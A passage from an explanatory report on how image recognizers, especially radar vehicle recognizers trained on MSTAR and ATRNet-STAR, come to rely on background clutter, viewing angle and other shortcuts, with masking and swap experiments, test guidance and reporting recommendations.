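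The clutter share describes a recognizer's scores, and the recognizer changes a correct answer only when another class scores higher than the correct one. A clutter share of 35% therefore does not mean that accuracy would fall by 35 points on new ground.

### What US test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of systems that use AI. It requires an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must represent the conditions of use and include examples outside the range of the training data. Test plans must also explain how the test images relate to the training images, such as in their origin.

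These rules could expose a background shortcut, but they do not guarantee it. A near-duplicate of a training image still counts as a different example. The manual does not specifically require a check for reliance on the background, but it suggests measuring how similar the test set is to the training set, which would help if the measure took location into account.

The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing comes closer. It calls for assurance that a model is "making decisions for the right reasons" and has not just been lucky on a small number of test cases, and it recommends methods including saliency maps, Shapley values and LIME. Guidebooks carry less force than manuals, because instructions and manuals state what the department requires, while guidebooks supply detail (Jordan and Sparrow, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025).

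The guidebook's list mixes methods that examine the finished model with methods that train new ones. Its versions of Shapley values and of the "drop column" test, which leaves out one input at a time, both involve retraining, so they measure what a new model could learn without that input, as target-only training does. Li and colleagues compute Shapley values without changing the network. A contractor could follow the guidebook's definition correctly and still not find out whether the model the army is buying relies on the ground.

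According to the guidebook, the government sometimes cannot test a system's machine-learning component separately. Testers then cannot feed the component masked or swapped images, so they have to move real vehicles or take the system to new places.

### A test sequence for a vehicle recognizer

An evaluator with access to the recognizer and its training images could proceed in this order, starting with the cheapest steps:

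1. List the sites, dates and sensor settings for each class, and look for any that belong to only one class.
2. Train new networks on backgrounds, on targets and on mask positions, using the original split, and repeat each with several random starting points. Shaya calls the background and target controls cheap, since they need only two extra training runs.
3. Mask the target, the shadow and the background for the finished recognizer, separately and in combination, with several kinds of filling.
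4. Swap backgrounds within sites and between them, and record which classes the wrong answers name.
5. Draw heat maps for a sample of right and wrong answers, and test every suspicious region by changing it.
6. Collect images at new sites with the same sensor, viewing angles and vehicles, and photograph the same ground empty.

The results make sense only in combination:

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
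|---|---|
| Background-only training stays near chance | The background holds little information that this kind of network can learn |
| Background-only training does well, but swaps between sites do no more harm than swaps within a site | The information is there, but the recognizer makes little use of it |
| Swaps between sites do much more harm, and errors name the class whose ground the tester used | The recognizer treats the ground as evidence for the class |
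| Both kinds of swap do equal and serious harm | The editing disturbs the recognizer, or it depends on the exact patch of ground |
| Mask positions alone give a high score | Placement in the frame reveals the class, so the background-only score is too high |
| Hiding either target or background changes little | Each is enough by itself, and Shapley interactions or swaps are needed to tell more |
| Swaps do little harm, but accuracy collapses at new sites | Something else changed, such as the viewing angle, or the swaps missed the relevant cue |

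If the recognizer passes the swap tests and keeps its accuracy at several new sites, the evaluator has good evidence that it does not depend on the original ground. That evidence applies only to the version tested. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, every retraining changes a model's performance by an amount that generally can't be predicted, so the evaluator should save the masked and swapped images and retest each new version on them.

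## Background reliance in the MSTAR radar images

Most measurements of background reliance in radar recognition come from one image collection, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). It has been the main benchmark for recognizing vehicles in SAR images for more than 25 years, and networks now classify about 99% of its standard test images correctly. Researchers have known for about twenty years that the ground in these images contains clues to the vehicle's identity, but they disagree about how much the networks use them.

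### What a radar chip shows

A SAR sensor sends out pulses and records the echoes. The brightness of each point in the image is the strength of the echo from a small patch of the scene, so the image has no color and shows only part of an object's shape. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points in the middle of the chip. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues explain that surfaces facing the radar return the strongest echoes. Corners also return strong echoes over a wide range of viewing angles. The far side of the vehicle is faint because the radar does not illuminate it directly.

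The vehicle's radar shadow lies behind it and is nearly black. The shadow gets longer as the depression angle, or the radar's angle below the horizontal, gets smaller. The rest of the chip is clutter, here mostly grass. It looks grainy because each point of the image combines echoes from many stalks, which partly reinforce and partly cancel each other.

These regions are not perfectly separate. Echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can appear outside the vehicle's outline, and Belloni and colleagues point out that these echoes contain information about the vehicle's height. A network that uses the area just outside the outline may therefore be using echoes from the vehicle.

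### How the collection was made

According to Pulella, Sica and colleagues, SAR target recognition began with military uses of high-resolution radar and now also helps with disaster relief and ship tracking. The MSTAR images come from the early military work. Sandia National Laboratories collected them in the 1990s for DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, using radar that could separate points about 30 centimeters apart.

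The standard test has ten classes: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four lighter armored vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Chips are usually 128 pixels on a side, and a vehicle covers roughly 40 by 40 pixels, about a tenth of the chip.

Developers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. On flat ground, this small change lengthens the shadow of a 2.5-meter-tall vehicle by little more than a meter. The same individual vehicles appear in both sets, on similar or identical ground. The standard test is therefore much closer to a random split than to a test on scenes held out of training.

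"Standard test" can refer to more than one set of images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2021), a survey, lists two common ten-class versions. One includes every vehicle that the collectors imaged for each type, and the other limits the BMP-2 and T-72 classes to one particular vehicle each. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable to within a percentage point.

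### Training on clutter, target or shadow alone

The first warnings came from Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005. Shaya reports that they showed several recognition methods scored high by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against assuming that results on MSTAR would carry over to real conditions. Li and colleagues cite the 2005 paper among those in which a classifier beat guessing on clutter patches that contained no target. This is a form of background-only training, so the result is evidence about the collection more than about any particular recognizer.

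These warnings came about ten years before deep networks became common in radar recognition, so the clutter was already informative for older methods.

In 2018, F. Zhou, Wang and others trained a deep network on background clutter alone. Shaya reports that it was over 40% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya's 2026 reproduction, which used a much larger network, reached 73.3%. The difference suggests that a background-only score is a lower limit on how much the background reveals about the target, since a weak network may miss information that a stronger one can extract.

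According to Shaya, Heiligers and Huizing (2018) drew Grad-CAM heat maps for a network that scored 97.6% and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. They also used outlines of the vehicles and shadows to isolate each region, and reported scores of 97.2% for the vehicle alone and 77.0% for the shadow alone.

The 97.2% for the vehicle alone is only 0.4 points below the score on whole chips, so if the heat maps are right, the network used clutter that it hardly needed. The 77.0% shows that the outline of a shadow carries a lot of information about the vehicle's type. This isn't evidence of reliance on clutter, because the vehicle causes the shadow, but whether a shadow should count as part of the target depends on what the system is for.

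*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP for Deep Learning SAR Data Classification* (2022) drew the opposite conclusion from similar maps, that its own network used only the target and not the clutter. It acknowledged that earlier work had found classification based on clutter.

Both findings could be true, because the two studies examined different networks. But heat maps are weak evidence that clutter plays no role. A network might rely on how bright the vehicle is compared with the grass, and its heat map could still put most of the heat on the vehicle. Changing the grass and checking the network's answers would test directly whether clutter matters. The large losses after Geng and colleagues' clutter swaps suggest that at least some networks would fail that test.

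### Blacking out regions for a finished network

Belloni and colleagues carried out the most detailed masking test. They further trained AlexNet, a convolutional network already trained on ordinary photographs, on MSTAR until it scored 98%. Then they blacked out the target, the shadow or the clutter in the test images, in every combination, without retraining the network.

| Visible regions | Correct answers |
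|---|---|
| Target, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target alone | 34% |
| Clutter alone | 23% |
| Shadow alone | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. The black filling probably caused some of that drop, so the network may depend less on a vehicle's surroundings than the result implies. The shadow was already nearly black, yet painting it black lowered accuracy by 33 points, and for the BRDM-2 accuracy fell from 99% to 13%. Either this network relies heavily on the faint detail inside the shadow, or a patch of perfect black disrupts it. Belloni and colleagues recommended repeating the test with a filling that resembles clutter.

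Accuracy also varied widely between vehicles. From the target alone, the network correctly identified 99% of the ZSU-23/4 images but only 3% of the BRDM-2 images. From the clutter alone, it identified 97% of the ZIL-131 images, 70% of the BTR-70 images and none of the T-72 images.

Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may label a picture "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain. If it did so for most pictures of bare grass, it could score 97% on the ZIL-131 without having learned anything about the grass near that truck. Without the ZIL-131, the average for clutter alone falls from 23% to about 14%, not far above guessing. The BTR-70's high score is better evidence of background reliance, since a network can't have two default labels for the same picture. Belloni and colleagues attribute that score to a correlation between the clutter in the training and test images.

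In a separate experiment, they rotated and shifted the chips so that all the vehicles lined up, then trained a network on them. They moved a black 11-by-11-pixel square across the test images and recorded the share of images the network classified correctly at each position. The small square leaves most of the image intact, so it is less likely to disrupt the network's classifications than blacking out the whole background.

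For the T-72 and several other vehicles, covering the turret hurt recognition the most. For the bulldozer, the cab and the blade were the important parts. This is good evidence that the network used the vehicles. The exceptions were the BRDM-2 and the BTR-70, where covering the vehicle hurt recognition less than covering the ground around it. A less accurate network, trained without randomly shifted copies of the images, seemed to rely on the ground for the 2S1 and the ZIL-131 as well.

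A test that hides one region at a time, such as the moving square, can miss cues that appear in several places. The map for the ZIL-131 had no critical region. Belloni and colleagues thought that the network might recognize this long truck by any of several parts, or might default to that label when uncertain.

### Why the clutter gives away the class

Li and colleagues calculated Shapley values for eight networks. Clutter supplied more than a quarter of the score for the correct class in all eight, and it supplied more than the target did in four.

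To explain the result, Li and colleagues measured the signal-to-clutter ratio, the average brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground around it, in decibels. This ratio varies widely between vehicle types but barely differs between training and test images of the same type. The table shows their measurements alongside two of Belloni and colleagues' masking results.

| Vehicle | Ratio in training images (dB) | Ratio in test images (dB) | Correct from clutter alone | Correct from target alone |
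|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTR-70 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 70% | 6% |
| BMP-2 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 9% | 7% |
| BRDM-2 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 37% | 3% |
| BTR-60 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 2% | 30% |
| 2S1 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 8% | 3% |
| T-72 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0% | 16% |
| T-62 | 13.8 | 14.5 | 0% | 26% |
| ZIL-131 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 97% | 36% |
| D7 | 16.6 | 17.3 | 0% | 88% |
| ZSU-23/4 | 16.7 | 17.3 | 4% | 99% |

In the training images, the average BTR-70 was about 2.9 times as bright as its surroundings, and the average ZSU-23/4 about 6.9 times. That is a difference of 7.4 decibels, while no vehicle type's ratio changes by more than 0.7 decibels between training and test. A network could therefore learn a rough rule, such as that a vehicle that hardly stands out from the grass is probably a BTR-70, and the rule would also work on the standard test images.

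The networks seem to have used something like this, since Li and colleagues found that most of them tended to rely on clutter for the types with low ratios. In A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, the target's contribution was negative for the four types with the lowest ratios, meaning that replacing those vehicles with noise would, on average, have raised the score for the correct class. The four include the BTR-70 and BRDM-2, the vehicles that Belloni and colleagues' network recognized better from the ground than from the vehicle itself.

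The same cue may explain part of Belloni and colleagues' result for the target alone. Blacking out the surroundings makes the vehicle stand out far more than it does in any real chip. A network that used the ratio would tend to label vehicles as the D7 or the ZSU-23/4, the types that stand out most. It would score very well on those two and badly on the rest, which is close to what happened. Across the ten types, the ratio and the target-only score have a rank correlation of about 0.8. This is only a possible explanation, because Belloni and colleagues reported the share of vehicles labeled correctly but not which wrong labels the others received. The D7 and the ZSU-23/4 may also simply be easier to recognize.

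The ratio can be high because the grass is dark or because the vehicle reflects radar strongly, which is a real property of the vehicle. Li and colleagues also listed the brightness of the clutter, which was about two and a half times as high around the BTR-70 as around the ZSU-23/4. But the software that converted the radar data into image files rescaled the brightness, which can darken the grass around a strong reflector, so the measurements don't prove that the collectors parked the BTR-70 on brighter grass.

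Shaya adjusted contrast using only the visible pixels, which avoids this problem. A network trained on clutter still scored 73.3%, so the clutter must contain some information that does not come from the vehicle's brightness.

### Brightness and texture

Li and colleagues tested the brightness explanation by retraining the networks on altered images. They brightened or darkened the clutter in each training chip so that the ratio took a random value between 11 and 14 decibels, regardless of the vehicle. If the ratio had been the only cue in the clutter, the clutter would no longer have helped the networks tell the vehicles apart during training.

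| Network | Weights (millions) | Clutter share before | Clutter share after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 36% | 7% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27% | 11% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31% | 24% | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33% | 24% | 93.1% | 83.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34% | 23% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39% | 37% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
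| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 38% | 36% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 50% | 45% | 98.2% | 95.2% |

The change removed most of the clutter's influence on the two smallest networks but very little of it on the three largest. Because the pattern of bright and dark points stayed intact, Li and colleagues concluded that the large networks had memorized this pattern, the texture of the clutter.

The experiment is good evidence that the ratio is one of the cues, because the researchers changed it and the clutter's influence fell in all eight networks. The evidence on texture is less direct, because nobody changed the texture while keeping the brightness the same. The researchers inferred the role of texture by ruling out one other cue. The networks also differ in more than size. The largest ones started from weights trained on photographs, and Li and colleagues note that a network's design and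 training method also affect how much it uses clutter.

Test accuracy fell in every network, by between 3 and 15 points. Li and colleagues explain that the change made the clutter in the training images less like the clutter in the test images, which kept their original brightness. Removing the brightness cue in this way therefore lowers a network's score on the standard test, even if the network depends less on the ground.

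Nobody has established what physically caused the differences in clutter. Li and colleagues suspected the vegetation but did not measure it. Neither they nor Belloni and colleagues cite a record of where each vehicle stood, the date, and the condition of the grass, apparently because no such record is public. Without one, outsiders cannot separate differences between patches of grass from differences between days or radar settings. For types with two or three individual vehicles, they also can't tell whether those vehicles all stood on the same patch of ground.

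### What a score of 99% means

A network that scores 99% on MSTAR is almost certainly using the vehicles or their shadows, because networks of the same design that Shaya trained on clutter alone reached about 75% at most. Belloni and colleagues' results for turrets and bulldozer blades also support this conclusion.

The score also stays high without the clutter. Using the target alone lowered it by less than half a point for Heiligers and Huizing and by 0.6 points for Shaya. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) even found that accuracy improved with less background. They trained two common networks on the central part of each chip, with the rest blacked out, and accuracy fell steadily as they enlarged the visible area from 40 by 40 pixels to the whole chip.

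In MSTAR, networks trained on clutter alone do far better than guessing, so background features can help recognition. Dong and colleagues inferred the opposite, reasoning that the ground has no meaningful connection with the vehicle. Their smallest crop also removed most of the shadow along with the grass. Still, like the other results, theirs shows that a network can pass this test comfortably with little of the ground visible.

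The clutter matters more because the test score doesn't show how much a network relies on it. One network can reach 98% mainly from the shape of the vehicles and another from a mixture of shape, contrast and grass. A network that relies more on clutter can even score higher. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy of Li and colleagues' eight networks, 98.2%, and clutter supplied half of its score. AM-CNN was one point less accurate and relied on clutter about half as much. One point is 32 images in the version of the test that Shaya used, which has 3,203 test images. A buyer who chose between two recognizers because of such a small gap in accuracy would be ignoring a much larger difference in how they reach their answers.

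## What a change of scene does to a radar recognizer

MSTAR can't show what happens when vehicles move to new ground. Liu, Li and colleagues note in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) that it covers three grasslands, but that most of its public images come from one location. They built a much larger collection, also called ATRNet-STAR, partly to avoid the "pseudo-correlation between target and background" in MSTAR. The new collection covers several kinds of scene, so researchers can train a network in some and test it in others.

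### The ATRNet-STAR collection

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology hired a company to fly a radar drone around 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and trucks. The drone circled each site at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Two of the five scenes, sandstone and bare soil, are open ground. The other three are a city, a factory and a woodland, with buildings or trees near the vehicles. Only 11 of the 40 types appear on bare soil and in the woodland.

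The published total of 194,324 images counts almost every view twice, because the collection includes each in two geometric versions. Shaya used one version, which has 97,375 chips. Liu and colleagues divide these chips in two ways that matter here:

- The random split assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing, so every scene is in both parts.
- The scene split uses the 19,584 chips from open ground for training and the 77,791 chips from the city, factory and woodland for testing.

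The random split is an easier test than its size suggests. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations, the combinations of horizontal and vertical waves sent and received, so four chips show the same vehicle on the same patch of ground from the same direction. When the random split holds out one of these chips, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

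The training set of the scene split is also less varied than its size suggests. On sandstone, 40 types, 4 depression angles, 12 directions, 2 frequency bands and 4 polarizations multiply to 15,360, exactly the number of chips. The same calculation also gives the number of chips on bare soil. Each view of a vehicle therefore appears in eight chips, one for each combination of band and polarization, so the 19,584 training chips show only 2,448 different views.

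Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers on both splits, and all of them did far worse on new scenes. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, fell from 96.0% to 16.5%. HDANet, which also learns to mark the target's outline during training, did best on new scenes, at 33.6%. It scored only 89.1% on the random split, so anyone choosing between these two networks by that split alone would have picked ConvNeXt, which was about half as accurate on new scenes.

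### Accuracy with and without the vehicle

Liu and colleagues suspected that background clutter caused much of this loss, but they didn't measure its effect separately. Shaya measured it by training a version of ConvNeXt on whole chips, on backgrounds alone and on targets alone. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs with different random starting points. The third column of results comes from chips held out at random from the open scenes used for training.

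| Visible to the network | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Chance level | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

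For the MSTAR background test, Shaya blanked each chip except for a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around its edge. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8% on these frames, so scoring above chance from the ground alone does not require a large, pretrained network. When the frame was only 8 pixels wide, the small network still scored 39.9%, four times the chance level.

On ATRNet-STAR's random split, a network can identify the vehicle from the background 25 times as often as it would by guessing. It more likely relies on the particular patch of ground than on the kind of terrain, because all 40 types stood in the same city, at the same factory and on the same sandstone. Liu and colleagues mention moving the vehicles around in the city and factory scenes, but only occasionally because of the cost, and they mention no such moves on sandstone. If each vehicle stayed in one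 place there, a network could identify it from its surroundings.

The four polarizations probably also raise the 63.3% score. Shaya limited training to 800 chips per type, or about 30% of the collection after setting some aside for validation. At that rate, about two in three test chips would have had a counterpart in the training set showing the same ground in another polarization. Part of the score may therefore come from matching near-duplicates, which would not help at any other site.

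### Why the reversal is stronger evidence

Background-only scores don't show whether a network trained on whole chips uses the ground, but the results on new scenes provide evidence about this. The whole-chip network received everything the target-only network did, plus the surroundings. If it had learned to ignore the surroundings, it should have done about as well as the target-only network on new scenes. It scored 8 points lower, although it had scored 2 points higher on the training scenes. The earlier example with two cues predicts this pattern for a rule that gives weight to the ground.

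The reversal appeared in all three new scenes. Showing only the target raised accuracy from 23.9% to 32.5% at the factory, from 22.2% to 30.2% in the city and from 20.0% to 23.9% in the woodland. The background alone gave 6.9% accuracy in these scenes, less than 2 points above what a network achieved from the position of the mask, so almost nothing learned about the original backgrounds carried over.

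However, surroundings can cause a network to make errors in two ways. It may have learned to associate a certain patch of sand with a certain truck, and then respond to something similar at the factory. Or, without having learned any such link, it may treat a bright wall beside the vehicle as part of the vehicle. Only the first is a shortcut in the sense of the tank story. Blanking the surroundings removes both problems, so the 8 points may come from both.

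The official scene split cannot separate the effect of walls and trees from a learned link between ground and vehicle, because it always trains on open ground and tests on cluttered ground. A researcher could instead train a network on sandstone and test it on bare soil, using the 11 vehicle types that appear in both. Walls and trees would then have little effect, so any remaining advantage for the target-only network would be better evidence of a learned link.

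Shaya's study is a single-author preprint. Shaya wrote the code with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude and published it so that others can check it. The three runs gave similar results, but they used the same three test scenes, so they can't show how much the result would vary at other sites. The vehicles are civilian, and armored vehicles may stand out from the ground more or less than cars do. Shaya also filled the hidden areas with zeros, though the networks were trained on images with the same blank areas.

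### Why accuracy stays low without the background

Even the target-only network was wrong on more than two-thirds of the chips from new scenes. Between the training scenes and the new ones, accuracy fell 74 points for the whole-chip network and 64 for the target-only network, so hiding most of the background reduced the drop by only about 10 points.

The background's real share could be somewhat larger, since the visible square around a typical vehicle was still more than two-thirds ground. But much of the remaining loss probably comes from changes in how the vehicles themselves appear. Liu and colleagues describe two that no mask around the vehicle can undo:

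- Occlusion happens when a building or tree stands between the radar and the vehicle and weakens or blocks its echoes. Some vehicles were so hidden that nobody could label them.
- Layover happens because a radar places each echo according to its distance. The top of a tall tree can be closer to the radar than its foot, so the image shows the treetop shifted toward the radar, where it may cover a vehicle.

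The shadows that help to identify vehicles on open ground are also less distinct in these scenes.

A difference in viewing direction is a less likely cause. The training scenes have a view every 30 degrees around the vehicle and the city has one every 5 degrees, so many city chips show a vehicle from a direction missing in training. But the factory images are also 30 degrees apart, and Shaya's whole-chip network did only 1.7 points better there than in the city. Depression angle can't explain much either, because all four angles appear in both the training and test sets.

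In the woodland, the official ConvNeXt scored 4.2% and Shaya's version scored 20.0%. Guessing among the 11 vehicle types present there would give 9.1%, so the official network must often have named vehicles that were not in the woodland. Such a large gap between two versions of one design shows how much results on new scenes depend on the details of training. A difference of a few points between two networks on this test therefore means little unless the same researcher trained both in the same way.

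### Does pretraining on radar images help?

Shaya trained ConvNeXt on radar chips after it had already been trained on ordinary photographs. A network trained on more radar images might rely more on the vehicle. To test this, Shaya used SARATR-X, a foundation model, which developers pretrain on a large, varied collection of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks.

In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained their network without labels on about 180,000 radar images from 14 collections. They hid parts of each image and trained the network to predict where the brightness changes in those parts and by how much. It did not have to predict the exact brightness, which is grainy in radar images. They cited MSTAR's background problem as a reason for combining so many collections. They also wanted the network to learn how objects relate to their context.

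Shaya then trained SARATR-X and ConvNeXt on the same chips.

| Test | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, whole chip | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR random split, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR new scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR new scenes, target only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

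With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt on both collections, in every run. The comparison on ATRNet-STAR is cleaner, because MSTAR was one of the 14 pretraining collections and ATRNet-STAR was not. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to represent terrain texture very well, but has not tested this explanation.

The background-only scores don't establish Shaya's conclusion that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. They show only how much each network can extract from the ground when it has nothing else. On new scenes, which provide more relevant evidence, hiding the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points and ConvNeXt's by 8.0, and the 1.3-point difference is within the variation between runs. These results suggest that pretraining on radar images did not eliminate reliance on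 the background, but they don't suggest that it increased that reliance.

The official benchmark has the opposite ranking on new scenes, with SARATR-X at 19.5% and ConvNeXt at 16.5%. One possible reason is that Shaya adjusted all of SARATR-X, while Liu and colleagues kept some of its early layers fixed because they had found that networks of its type tended to overfit when they adjusted every weight.

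The same benchmark allows a fairer test of radar pretraining because it includes HiViT, the design on which SARATR-X is based, pretrained on photographs rather than radar images. HiViT scored 86.8% on the random split and 15.8% on new scenes, compared with 96.4% and 19.5% for SARATR-X. Radar pretraining seems to have added almost 10 percentage points on familiar scenes and about 4 on new ones.

Newer models score higher, but this doesn't settle whether they can recognize targets in a new scene. *SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR after training only a simple final layer on a small number of labeled chips. But the pretraining images included 68,091 from ATRNet-STAR, exactly as many as in the training part of the random split. If these were the same chips, the network had already processed images from all five scenes, and none of the ground in the test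 was new to it. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 116 models, warns that such overlap may affect tests of how well radar foundation models transfer to new data.

### Viewing angle as a shortcut

Other properties of a collection besides the surroundings can also become shortcuts. In separate experiments, Shaya varied the depression angles in the training images and always used 230 chips per vehicle type. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

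Adding a second training angle without adding more chips lowered accuracy. A network that Shaya trained only on chips from 30 degrees scored 71.0% on images at 45 degrees. When half of the training chips came from 15 degrees instead, the score fell to 63.9%, because the network had fewer examples from the angle closest to the test.

An army's reference library usually covers some vehicles at more angles than others. To imitate this, Shaya divided the 40 types into four groups of ten. Each group in turn had all its 230 training chips at a single angle, while the other 30 types had half their chips at that angle and half at the test angle.

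| Training angle of the incomplete types → test angle | Accuracy on them when no type has chips at the test angle | Accuracy on them when the other 30 types do | Share of their chips given the name of one of those 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The incomplete types had the same number of training chips at the same angle in both cases. They did worse only because the library now contained better information about other vehicles.

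This fits the definition of a shortcut. Every training chip at 60 degrees belonged to one of the 30 complete types, so the rule "an image from this angle shows one of these 30" held throughout training. It failed in the test, where all 40 types appeared at that angle. The mix of training chips also biased the network toward the ten incomplete types at 15 degrees, where they made up 40% of the chips (2,300 of 5,750) but only a quarter of the types.

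The errors follow this pattern. At the largest gap, the network misidentified 91.0% of the chips from incomplete types, and it labeled 89.5% of all the chips from those types as one of the complete types. Those labels made up about 98% of its errors. Random wrong answers would have given 77%, because 30 of the 39 possible wrong types were complete. Shaya did not repeat this experiment with masks, so the network could have recognized the angle from the vehicle, its shadow or the ground.

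Someone using the system would find this failure hard to notice, because the network still correctly identified 68.6% of the chips from complete types at 60 degrees. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but reports only which types the network chose, not its confidence. As a simple precaution that doesn't depend on confidence, software can compare the radar's known angle with the angles in the library for each possible type, and send the image to an analyst if the gap for any plausible type is large.

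### What to report beside an accuracy figure

Shaya recommends that papers on radar recognition give several other results next to each accuracy:

- the background-only and target-only scores, with the size of the mask
- the mask-position score, if the vehicles are not all in the center of the chip
- for tests at new angles, the gap to the nearest training angle, and whether the amount of training data stayed the same.

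The background-only and target-only scores are most useful when researchers report them for both the random split and new scenes, because readers can see a reversal only by comparing the two. For foundation models, a list of the pretraining collections is just as necessary, because without it readers cannot tell whether a test scene was new to the network.

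## Background cues in photographs and infrared images

Outside radar, the best evidence that recognizers use the background comes from photographs of animals and everyday objects. Researchers have measured the effect by changing the background or the location and counting the errors. Other cases rest on the account of someone involved who published no data. A few are hearsay with no named witness. Most of the military cases belong to these two weaker groups.

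### Aircraft and sky, boats and water

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The first was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarizes the edges and textures in each part of a picture and adds up the evidence. The second was a deep network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL. Both were good at finding aircraft. The older classifier scored 79 and the network 88, where 100 means that every picture with an aircraft ranks above every picture without one.

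Heat maps suggested that the network and the older classifier relied on different parts of the picture. The network concentrated on the body of the aircraft. The older classifier also responded to the aircraft, but it relied heavily on clear sky in the top corners, and a tree covering that sky counted against the label "aeroplane". For boats, it relied mainly on water at the bottom of the picture. When the researchers tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the older classifier labelled it "aeroplane", while the network still detected evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline.

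The evidence on sky and water consists mostly of heat maps, and one shipwreck is a very small test. The evidence on horses is stronger because the researchers altered the pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom, which apparently nobody had noticed in years of using the collection. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse. It also classified a sports car as a horse after they added the tag to the car's picture. Removing the tag hardly affected the network.

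Lapuschkin and colleagues also calculated how much each classifier used the surroundings:

*μ* = average heat per pixel outside the object's box / average heat per pixel inside it

They counted only pixels that supported the correct answer. The ratio was much lower for the network in most classes, but the background can still contribute a lot in total when the ratio is low. If a picture has four times as many supporting pixels outside the box as inside, a ratio of 0.25 means the background supplies as much evidence as the object.

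The network had a weakness of its own, which the researchers missed when they checked its heat maps by eye. They then used a program to group similar heat maps, and one group, from aircraft pictures, showed heat along the top and bottom edges. The network accepted only square images, so its developers had filled out oblong photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For an aircraft in flight, this usually added strips of plain blue above and below the original photograph.

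To check, the researchers filled the strips with other material. Random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" the most. In photographs without aircraft, strips of plain, sky-like color raised the score. The effect was larger in about 3,800 wide pictures, with strips at the top and bottom, than in about 900 tall ones, with strips at the sides. This is good evidence that the network treated plain sky as a sign of an aircraft, though the researchers did not think sky was its main cue. They reported changes in the score rather than how many answers changed.

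### Animals at new camera sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona measured how a new location affects image recognition. They used images from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera is fixed in place, so it photographs nearly the same background every time. Some cameras used an infrared flash at night. Unlike thermal images, the resulting images record reflected light.

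The researchers used 20 randomly chosen sites in the American Southwest: ten for training, nine for testing and one for adjusting the network. At the ten training sites, they trained on pictures from even-numbered days and tested on pictures from odd-numbered days. This prevented frames from the same burst from being split between the two sets, but both sets still showed the same bushes and rocks. They trained one classifier on whole pictures and another on pictures cropped to a box around the animal.

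| Share of wrong answers | Familiar sites | New sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11 points |

Each site had its own mix of species, so a network that recognized a particular clearing could predict reasonably well which animal was in it. The overall mix of species was similar in the training and test sites, so differences in how common each animal was probably do not explain the losses.

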